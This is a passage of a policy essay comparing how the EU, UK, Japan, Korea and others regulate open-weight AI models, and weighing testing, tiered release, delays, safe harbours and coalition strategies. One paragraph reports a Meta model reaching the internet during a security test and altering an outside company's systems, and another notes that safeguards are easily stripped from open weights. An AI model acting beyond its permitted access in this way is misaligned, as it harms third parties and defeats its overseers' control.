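
### Open source and European sovereignty

European governments also want open models for AI sovereignty, a goal unrelated to safety. They hope to run and govern the AI their countries depend on without permission from another state or company. Europe's loss of access to Fable 5 in June 2026 showed the kind of dependence they want to avoid.

The EU has put public money into open models. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 companies, universities and computing centres, began work in February 2025 on models for all the EU's official languages, with a budget of €37.4 million. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, released a model called Apertus that September, with its weights, data and code. Its larger version has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold.

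The exemption suits projects like these, since they get public support and avoid some paperwork. It doesn't help a European company that wants to publish a frontier model, because such a model would have systemic risk. This limit seems reasonable, even if critics could call it a contradiction. A company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford to test the result, and European hospitals and power companies would be among the victims if it published a dangerous model.

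Europe's larger difficulty is that it has few frontier open-weight models of its own to exempt or restrict. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a European company that wants to depend less on American services may build on Chinese weights and rely on a Chinese developer for new versions. Strict enforcement against Chinese models would remove this option before Europe has a replacement, which gives the Commission a reason to move slowly.

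### The United Kingdom

Britain has focused on testing models. The government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its technical staff are among the strongest of any government body in the field, and its measurements of open-weight models have informed the debate well beyond Britain. But no statute lets it demand a closed model from a developer or forbid a release, so it relies on companies agreeing to provide unreleased models for testing.

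Under this arrangement, AISI can download a model with published weights and study it without permission, in more depth than most companies would allow. But its findings about an unpublished model have no legal effect. If AISI learned that a company was about to publish the weights of a very dangerous model, it could warn the company and ministers, and ministers would have to persuade the company to wait.

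The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, said ministers would seek to establish "appropriate legislation" for those developers, but they had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The promise did not specify whether open-weight models would face the same rules as closed ones, or whether AISI would gain the power to delay a release.

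The UK government has been more willing to legislate against tools with a single criminal purpose. Its Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025 proposed making it a crime to create, possess or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This would ban the release of some model weights outright. Such a ban is easier to justify than a limit on frontier models, because nobody has a legitimate use for a model designed to produce these images.

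A British law restricting the release of AI models would bind few companies, but they include an important one, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and develops Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The government would have to weigh its influence over DeepMind against the chance that Google would move the work to another country.

### Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and Australia

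Japan does not require developers to get permission before publishing a frontier model's weights. The AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance, but the Act sets no penalties and gives them no power to block a model. Japan's AI Safety Institute can test open weights, as it did with GLM-5.3, but cannot stop their release.

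South Korea allows developers to publish model weights but sets conditions for the largest models. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the strictest safety duties start at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act contains no general exemption for open-source models. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which would hardly deter a company that had spent millions on training. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It has been giving Korean companies computing power to build national models and encouraging them to publish the weights.

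**Canada.** No statute restricted the publication of AI models after the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was suspended. Under the bill, a minister could have ordered a company to stop offering a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The government wrote in its explanatory document that publishing open-source models would not in itself trigger the duties for making a system available, since a model alone was not a complete system. This would have left a large gap, because an attacker can turn downloaded weights into a working system with free software. Canada was left with a voluntary 2023 code for generative AI and a safety institute it founded in 2024.

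**India.** On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry told online platforms to get its explicit approval before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Startups and investors objected, and two weeks later the ministry dropped this requirement and instead required labels warning that a model might be unreliable. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for now and favoured voluntary measures. The government can order internet companies to block a website on grounds such as national security or public order. It could use this power to block a model's download page, but people could still get the file elsewhere.

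In September 2024, the Australian government proposed mandatory "guardrails" that would have required developers of general-purpose models to test them before and after release. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection and crime, and announced a new AI safety institute. Under that plan, a developer could publish a frontier model's weights without meeting any AI-specific conditions.

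The table is based on the texts named in its first column. "Not needed" means the text imposed no binding duties from which an open model could be exempt.

| Jurisdiction and text | Duties before release | Exemption for open models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Copyright policy and training summary; with systemic risk, also notification, testing and risk reduction | From documentation duties, but not with systemic risk | Yes, if the provider appears to have broken the Act |
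| UK: no frontier AI statute at the end of 2025 | None; voluntary testing by AISI | Not needed | None specific to AI models |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act, 2025 | None with penalties | Not needed | None; guidance only |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Risk assessment and reduction above 10²⁶ operations | None | Orders to stop or correct a violation |
| Canada: voluntary code, 2023 | None binding | Not needed | None; the lapsed bill included one |
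| India: governance guidelines, November 2025 | None binding | Not needed | None specific to AI models; can block websites |
| Australia: National AI Plan, December 2025 | None specific to AI | Not needed | None specific to AI models |

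## Rules between a ban and free publication

A government can regulate open weights without banning them. It can require tests, sort models into tiers, delay publication, limit downloads to vetted users, reward developers who meet certain conditions, or put duties on the companies that host models. Most of these proposals call for first testing what a model can do, and they differ mainly in what happens if the model turns out to be dangerous.

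### Anthropic's position

In the July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Amodei described two dangers. The greater one is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Publishing the weights makes no difference to this danger. The worst case may be a model that Beijing trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. The lesser danger is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will act against their developers' intentions. Amodei thinks open weights may make this danger worse.

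Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category and wants testing to determine whether they are more dangerous than closed ones. He would require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would exempt weaker models from startups and universities. He also wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. China makes too few chips of its own, so he thinks it could not then build stronger models than American companies do. He wants the government to deter industrial-scale distillation as well, which he says can bring a laboratory with few chips to within a few months of the frontier, though not past it.

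The chip policy would reduce the first danger more than the second. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that much of developers' progress now comes from better algorithms and model designs, and that chip controls did not stop DeepSeek from producing highly competitive open-weight models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are later examples. None of these models overtook the best American ones, which fits Amodei's argument, but less capable models can still help criminals.

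Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks the Chinese government might cooperate against AI-made biological weapons out of self-interest.

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. This is an overstatement, because Amodei would leave most open models alone. The accusation is fairer for the strongest models. An open-weight model has to pass tests without outside filters, so a strict enough pass mark could exclude every open-weight model near the frontier, even if the rules didn't mention openness. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) takes a middle view. It finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but argues that restricting access may favour large AI companies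 and will not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers.

### Testing every capable model

A testing law would need a figure for "sufficiently capable", which Amodei did not give, and would have to say who runs the tests and what happens after a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework built around a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would therefore bind developers only when CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time. A late result is nearly useless for open weights, whereas CAISI can finish evaluating a closed model while the service runs.

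The framework relied on an industry of private assessors that did not yet exist. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent while only about five companies are at the frontier. That argument would be weaker if there were more open-weight developers, though a government could still limit its testing to the few models that matter.

Ordinary tests also work poorly for open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four practices for testing these models and reviews 37 families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family's developers had followed all four practices, and most had followed none. A rule requiring all four would therefore change what almost every open-weight developer does.

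One objection is that testing open models is pointless because attackers will strip out whatever safeguards the testers approved. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can remove closed models' safeguards too. This reply is weak, since safeguards are usually much easier to remove with the weights in hand. A better reply is that testers can assume the safeguards are gone, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and test what the model could do without them.

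MacCarthy's argument for consistent testing is more persuasive. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered an outside company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is no reason to test the successor less rigorously, though the administration's August framework reportedly exempts open-weight models.

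A developer could evade a testing rule by publishing a model that scores just below the limit and leaving others to train it further. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking ability through further training of the same base as GLM-5.2. Testers could do some further training themselves, but this would make the tests more expensive. If developers have to pay for them, the expense will weigh most on small companies that earn little from their models. Brookings warns that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones. Public funding for the tests would spare developers the expense, but they would still have to wait for the results.

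### Tiers of release

*Beyond the Binary*, which Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in July 2025 and republished in February 2026, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could use it in a "sandbox", an isolated system that lets people experiment with a model without giving them its weights. A model with no safe form of release would stay unpublished.

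Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds for each tier to government bodies such as AISI, which would work with specialists in fields like chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. They do not number the tiers or say what score would put a model in each. A developer would support its choice with a safety case, which sets out precise safety claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two.

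Two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, compared in *Beyond the Binary*, show why specialists are needed. The US National Academies studied specialised tools such as protein design software, while the RAND Corporation studied general-purpose models. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without expert help, but RAND was much more worried about how soon that might change. If one regulator read only the first report and another read only the second, they might put the same model in different tiers.

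Because a model can never move back from an open tier to a restricted one, a cautious regulator would start near-frontier models in a restricted tier and open them later. People outside the approved groups would have to wait for access. Özcan and colleagues accept that the strongest models may eventually exceed every safe tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them".

The scheme is also easy to evade while it is voluntary. In 2025 Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk that Claude Opus 4 could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few constraints, and it scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect, because those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons. But it shows that one company's caution achieves little without a shared standard.

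### Access for vetted users

*Beyond the Binary* bases its idea of verified downloads on access to medical data. Researchers who want data from UK Biobank or dbGaP, an American genetic database, must apply for access and meet security standards. This works for health data partly because a leak, though serious, does not make every other researcher's copy more dangerous. But if one approved user leaks a model's weights, everyone can get them without approval.

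More recipients mean a greater chance of a leak. Suppose each of 300 approved laboratories has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the file in a given year, through carelessness or theft, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (0.995)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78 percent

Meta's attempt to restrict LLaMA to approved researchers failed within days. A sandbox is much safer because the developer has only one copy to protect. It could still let researchers examine the model's internals if the developer allowed them to run their own code alongside the model, but few companies have offered outsiders this level of access.

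A developer or government agency would decide who qualifies, so this option needs published criteria and an appeals process to stop companies from rejecting their critics or governments from favouring their friends. Vetting also takes time that a victim of an attack may not have, as Hugging Face found in July. Developers would pay the running costs, which Özcan and colleagues think committed supporters of openness should be prepared to cover.

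### Delaying publication

Delaying a release is useful if defenders can use the time. Z.ai gave its security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights, and it chose the length of that delay itself. A government could instead test each model and set a longer delay for more dangerous ones.

To see how long such a delay might need to be, suppose that early access lets software makers find and fix the flaws a new model could exploit. Suppose also that well-run companies install half of the outstanding fixes every 30 days, while hospitals take 120 days to do the same.

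| Length of delay | Flaws still open at well-run companies (%) | Flaws still open at hospitals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 72 | 92 |
| 90 days | 13 | 59 |
| 180 days | 2 | 35 |

Two weeks is enough to begin repairs but not to finish them. Based on these numbers, a three-month delay would help well-run companies a great deal and hospitals much less.

Delaying the release of a model's weights stops helping once a rival publishes an equally capable model. In July, AISI measured that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months. If that gap still holds, an American company that published its best model's weights after a six-month delay would add little to what attackers could already download. The release would also offer the public less that was new, though people who distrust Chinese models might still want an American one.

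A developer could easily abuse a delay by announcing one but giving defenders no access, or by choosing only partners that are also customers. Thieves might also steal the weights during the delay. In biology, a delay of a few months would change little.

### A safe harbour for developers

A safe harbour protects a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer published in October 2026, proposes one that would make American companies release more weights. Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats such as theft and distillation. In exchange, Gupta, Fuller and Speer would have them publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable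 schedule, after each version passes an independent risk evaluation.

The schedule is meant to solve a commercial problem. American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so a business can't plan around the next one. Leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Regular releases would give customers an American alternative to Qwen or DeepSeek, and competition between hosts would keep its price low.

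The bargain would apply only to a company that claimed the protection. A company could try to satisfy it with small or dated models unless the law defined "capable". It would also have an incentive to let its model fail the evaluation, because failure would excuse it from publishing. Evaluators would therefore need to check for exaggerated dangers as well as hidden ones. Laboratories would lose some income from older models, and the public would bear the risk if an evaluation wrongly passed a dangerous model.

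*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) describes a bill already before Congress that is meant to ensure antitrust law does not deter legitimate cooperation on AI security. Companies have also asked for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development, but the Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Requiring the companies to publish their weights might answer that complaint, because it would help their competitors.

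A different safe harbour would protect publishers of weights from lawsuits over what other people do with altered copies. A developer might earn it by testing the model without safeguards, publishing the results and waiting a set period. That would reassure small companies worried about the SAFE AI Act's liability rules. The Institute for Security and Technology, however, favours liability for severe harm with no blanket safe harbour, which it sees as the backstop that gives force to a developer's other duties. A fair compromise would be to withdraw the protection if a developer hid a bad result or skipped a test.

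### Where to set the threshold

Any rule that exempts ordinary models needs a threshold, and governments have mostly based it on computing power. When the Commerce Department wrote its January 2025 export rule, it judged the number of training operations a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, which gives earlier warning than any test of ability, and an auditor can check the figure from the company's records.

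Computing power becomes a worse proxy for danger over time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 will take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028. It will be just as dangerous but will fall below American thresholds. Lowering the thresholds each year would cover many harmless models, because most developers spend computing power on things other than hacking or biology.

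A capability threshold is based on what regulators care about, so two equally dangerous models get the same treatment however their developers trained them. But nobody knows whether a model crosses the threshold until it exists. The score also depends on how hard the testers try, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to try hard. Regulators would need secret tests and would have to replace them as models improve.

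Marginal risk is the best guide to how much harm a restriction would prevent, but it is a poor trigger for one because it depends on what other companies have published. Two identical models could get opposite decisions a month apart. Developers would have a reason to wait for a reckless competitor to publish first and then publish without restriction. A company in Beijing could in effect determine what American developers may publish.

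The three measures work better in sequence. Computing power can determine who must notify the government and submit to tests, if officials can also require the same of the developer of a smaller model that shows signs of unusual ability. Capability can determine whether any restriction applies. Marginal risk, measured against both the latest available model and a world without such models, can then help determine how severe the restriction should be and when to lift it. The EU already does something like the first two steps, but gives marginal risk only a small formal role.

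dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* sets a higher bar for the most severe restriction. It would place each duty on whoever controls the relevant decision, and would block a release only on extraordinary evidence that product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That is a sensible burden of proof for most models. For biology it may be too high, since the clearest evidence would come from an attack.

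### Can a ban work once copies exist?

MacCarthy thinks a government can enforce a ban on a model that has failed its safety tests even after its weights have been published. People usually download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. Stout, who is much more hostile to restrictions, would also focus on the firms that provide access to models, and would drop export controls that do not achieve their aims.

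Khawam's point about chokepoints also applies to hosts. Hosts are a good chokepoint for a model the size of K3, but not for one that runs on a laptop, and a foreign host can serve either model from outside American jurisdiction. MacCarthy agrees that offshore facilities are the real gap and proposes closing it through cooperation with China.

Export law is also poorly suited to much of this. It covers what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so a rule that stopped American hosts from serving American customers would probably need a new statute, at least for an American model. Published weights are mostly outside export rules anyway. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds that controls on open models would require checks on users' identities and do little about misuse at home. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos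 defy traditional export control*, says that export controls have worked far less well for software and data than for physical goods. Chips are easier to control because they are physical and few companies make them, but chip controls affect future models and not those already in circulation.

*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that even the June order against Anthropic, whose closed model was easier to restrict, was hard to sustain while customers could find similar abilities elsewhere. The order also sent some customers towards models that Washington controls less. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights.

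Hosts would have practical difficulties too. A site can recognise an exact copy of a file from its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, but changing one weight changes the hash. Comparing the weights themselves would catch most fine-tuned copies but take more computation. Cloud companies that rent out bare machines often don't know which model a customer is running, and finding out could mean inspecting private work. The Biden administration proposed that cloud companies verify foreign customers and report large training runs, but the rule never took effect. A rule aimed at everyday use rather than training would cover far more customers.

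A ban can prevent harm even if some people evade it. MacCarthy compares it with gun control, which improves public safety although some criminals keep their guns. MacCarthy's other comparisons, with pirated films and child abuse images, are closer, because a gun can arm only one person at a time, while a single copy of a model can supply everyone. Bans have not eliminated pirated films or child abuse images, but have pushed them off respectable sites.

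How much a ban helps depends on who gets around it. In the invented case used earlier, 1,000 attackers manage 20 break-ins a year without a model and 50 with it. If a ban keeps the model from 800 of them, and all the attackers are equally skilled, break-ins fall from 50 to 26. But the 200 who evade it are likely to be the most capable. If they account for 30 of the 50 break-ins, the total falls only to 38.

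A ban that some people evade can still reduce the risk in biology, though people sometimes conclude that it is useless because a single success could be catastrophic. If ten people each have a 5 percent chance of causing an outbreak, the chance of at least one outbreak is 40 percent. If the ban stops eight of them, the chance falls to 10 percent. That is still far too high, which is a reason to act before publication, but a government that did not act in time should still restrict hosts.

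A ban would mostly burden legitimate users, because they would obey it. Hosts would also have to pay for checking files, and might remove harmless models to be safe. Requiring hosts to act only once an official notice names the model and the test it failed would limit this. It would also allow an appeal, one of the protections Vagle envisions for any licensing of weights.

### One model under each rule

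Suppose an American company wants to publish Osprey, a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights. The company trained it on 25 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Osprey solves 70 percent of the tasks in a test of exploit development, compared with 54 percent for the best open-weight model and 80 percent for the best closed one. In biology, Osprey is no more useful than models that people downloaded years ago.

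The table assumes that the company can sell Osprey as a closed service with filters, and that nobody else publishes anything as good.

| Rule | Who can use Osprey in the first month | Who can use it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Testing above 10²⁶ operations | Everyone | Everyone |
| Testing by capability, with no power to block | Everyone, after a public warning | Everyone |
| Testing by capability, with power to block | Customers of the closed service | Customers of the closed service |
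| Tiered release | Verified researchers and sandbox users | The same groups, unless regulators change the threshold |
| Delay of 90 days | Selected defenders | Everyone |
| Vetted access | Approved security teams | Approved teams, or everyone if a copy leaks |
| Manhattan Institute's safe harbour | Customers of the closed service | Everyone, if Osprey passes a later evaluation |
| Duties on hosts after publication | Everyone until hosts remove it | People with suitable hardware or a foreign host |

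Osprey falls below the American computing threshold but would exceed the European one. A capability rule would still restrict it despite its weakness in biology, because a sensible rule sets a separate limit for each danger rather than averaging them. An average would let through a model that was dangerous in only one way.

If a Chinese company publishes an equally good hacking model in the fifth month, a regulator that weighs marginal risk might allow Osprey's release, while one with a fixed capability limit would still block it. The restriction would then mainly protect the Chinese company from an American competitor.

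The 90-day delay suits Osprey, which is dangerous for its hacking ability, better than it would suit a model that was dangerous in biology. Software companies can repair many of the flaws in that time, but no health service can prepare for a new pathogen. If the danger were in biology, however, the developer might be able to train a new version without the dangerous texts and publish that. It would be much harder to remove Osprey's hacking ability and keep it good enough at programming to be worth publishing.

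## Whether allied democracies can act together

In the Osprey example, a Chinese release in the fifth month removed most of the reason for holding back the American model. Democracies that restrict releases together face the same problem, because their rules bind only developers under their own laws. The rules keep a dangerous ability from spreading only until somebody outside the group publishes it.

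### How much delay a coalition can gain

Suppose the members of a coalition withhold a model's weights for H months. The fastest outside developer would publish an equally capable model L months after the members could have done so. Then

delay gained = the smaller of H and L

If the members withhold the weights for 12 months and the outside developer is 4 months behind, the members gain only 4 months of delay, because attackers can use the outside model for the other 8.

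| Members withhold for (months) | Outside developer trails by (months) | Delay gained (months) | Months with only the outside model available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 12 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The last row now describes most allied companies that publish weights. Mistral's and Reflection's models trail the best Chinese open-weight models, so withholding them would not delay anything. A coalition's rule would gain time only if it covered a model better than any already available for download.

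A long restriction also costs the members users. Imagine that each month of real delay prevents $100 million of harm, after subtracting what legitimate users lose by waiting. Each month in which only the outside model is available costs the members $30 million in lost business and influence. Withholding for 12 months against a rival that trails by 4 months is then worth

(4 × 100) − (8 × 30) = $160 million

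Stopping after 4 months would be worth $400 million. If the rival trailed by only 2 months, the 12-month restriction would lose $100 million. The restriction would break even at a lag of about 2.8 months. The real cost could be higher, because some users who build products on the outside model will never switch back.

These figures favour a restriction that ends when an outside model catches up, since keeping it in place would not undo the outside release.

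At the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for hacking in July, a coalition's delay would be useful but short.

Adding members does not necessarily lengthen the delay. If Canada and Japan join but the fastest outside developer is in Beijing, the delay stays the same. China's participation would matter more here than that of all the remaining democracies combined. China might also stop publishing models for its own reasons. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable. If that is right, the next-fastest publisher may well be in a democracy, and a coalition's rule would matter much more than it does now.

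The lag also depends partly on what the members do. NTIA's *Geopolitical considerations*, part of its 2024 study of open weights, noted that leading laboratories had already used Llama 2's design and training process to build models of similar ability. Withholding weights might therefore slow outside developers as well, but it doesn't stop them from learning from closed models through distillation. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, asks in *Model Panic* whether limiting access to one provider controls an ability or "only controls who can use it easily". The arithmetic suggests that such a limit controls the ability for the first L months, and after that only how easily people can use it.

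### Keeping the strongest models closed and sharing them

One strategy is for democracies to keep their strongest models closed and give their allies access. Its best-known source is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which calls it an "entente" strategy. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support.

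The essay's bargain works much better if the best weights stay private, though open weights were not the essay's main subject. A coalition cannot offer access to a model as a reward for joining if anyone can download it.

Amodei has kept the main aim since then. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, again argued for arming democracies with AI and denying chips to autocracies, but it also called for limits on how democracies use AI against their own people. In the July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei cited that essay and again put the danger of an authoritarian lead first. The post does not propose sharing closed models as an alternative to publishing weights, so the whole strategy should not be treated as Anthropic's current position.

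The strategy works only if the coalition stays ahead and its members trust whoever controls the models. American companies still have the strongest models, but in June 2026 the US government gave its allies reason to doubt that they could rely on those models.

### How allies reacted to the June cut-off

When the US export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, European politicians with very different views called for AI sovereignty. They included Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

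Nolan (2026) collected more reactions for Fortune in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, objected to building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that the most capable models now help decide who wins wars.

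Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few hospitals can have depended on it. The politicians were reacting mainly to the precedent, which was still serious. Nolan cites official estimates that the EU gets more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing from outside. An order that also covered older models would have interrupted work that people had relied on for years.

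Businesses drew a similar conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) observed that possible regulation now gave companies another reason to use several AI suppliers. If customers avoided large contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies' growth would suffer, so American developers had a commercial interest in reassuring foreigners.

Europe had begun to respond before the cut-off. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a technological sovereignty package, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Its target is €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission had not settled how to pay for it. Only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who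 campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

Sovereignty is a strong objection to a strategy in which allies share closed models. An ally that agrees not to publish its own weights gives up something it controls in exchange for access that another government can withdraw. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that if the United States acts alone, it might gain leverage for a while but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. For the strategy to work, allies need to believe that their access will continue, especially during a dispute with Washington.

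### What access Washington has offered since

The leaders of the G7 met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the controls were still in force. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported, citing three diplomats, that they discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that both sides would benefit if "our citizens and companies can safely use the best AI models", quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

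AI executives at the summit supported a forum in which democracies would set common standards. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called these standards a possible "pathway" to continued access, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, an international body he once chaired that coordinates financial regulation. French President Emmanuel Macron also wanted a platform for democracies, but the leaders did not agree on a joint declaration about access, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

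The Financial Stability Board is a useful comparison because it cannot compel its members and works through shared standards and peer pressure. A similar forum for AI could make safety tests more consistent, but it could not have stopped the Commerce Department from sending its letter to Anthropic.

The trusted-partner idea survived, but mainly as a list of companies. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as a way for companies to get the most advanced models before public release, and found that outsiders did not understand how the list worked. No allied government appears to have received a public, binding guarantee that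 Washington will not cut off its access again.

A credible guarantee would probably need a notice period, an agreed list of reasons for suspending access, and some way to appeal. The United States could go further by letting an ally host a sealed copy of a model on its own territory, so that service would continue during a dispute. But each additional copy increases the risk of theft, and Washington might reasonably refuse to allow this for its strongest models.

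Allies have nevertheless moved closer to the United States on chips. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, gained ten partners at a summit on 25 and 26 June, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count 24 signatories. The founding declaration is not binding. The EU joined within two weeks of losing access to Fable 5, which suggests that European governments dislike depending on American technology but don't expect to have an alternative soon.

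### Whether open weights make a country independent

Downloaded weights protect a country from a sudden cut-off like the one in June, and many government-backed projects already build on open-weight models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of sovereign AI projects, counts 50 government-backed language model efforts outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 17 start from scratch, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, and 4 do both.

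How much independence this gives depends on what else the country has to get from abroad.

| What a country relies on | Who could cut it off | What the country would still have |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign closed model | The developer or its government | No access to the model |
| Downloaded weights on a foreign cloud | The cloud company or its government | The file, if it kept a copy |
| Downloaded weights on its own machines | No foreign developer | A working model that slowly becomes outdated |
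| New versions of an open-weight model | The developer or its government | The versions already published |
| Imported chips | The exporting governments | The chips already installed |

Suppose a ministry runs an open-weight model that is six months behind the best closed one, and the open model's developer then stops releasing new versions. Two years later, the ministry's copy is 30 months behind. It can still translate letters and summarise files as well as before, but it would be a poor defence against attackers with newer models.

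That possibility became more realistic in October, when Beijing proposed export controls on AI technology. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is not stopping open releases now but "is making clear that it can". It adds that a stop could be even more devastating for foreign start-ups and research institutions than for Chinese AI companies. "Devastating" seems too strong, because the foreign users' existing copies would keep working and the loss would come gradually, as they went without new versions. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise treated the proposal as a potential shift in Beijing's support for open weights.

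*Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the European think tank CFG, warns that adopting Chinese open weights uncritically would replace one European dependency with another. Europe would depend on China for new versions, but this dependency would be less severe than the one on American closed models. The US government could end Europe's use of Fable 5 in an evening, while the Chinese government cannot stop Europeans from running a copy of GLM-5.3 on a server in Lyon. Europeans using that copy would still have to worry about its political slant and any hidden flaws.

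A Lawfare article compares open weights with the cheap telephone equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The article argues that open weights play a similar role, because they cost almost nothing but are useless without the surrounding technology. The comparison is most convincing when a country also buys Chinese data centres and cloud services, since a model alone is easier to replace than a network.

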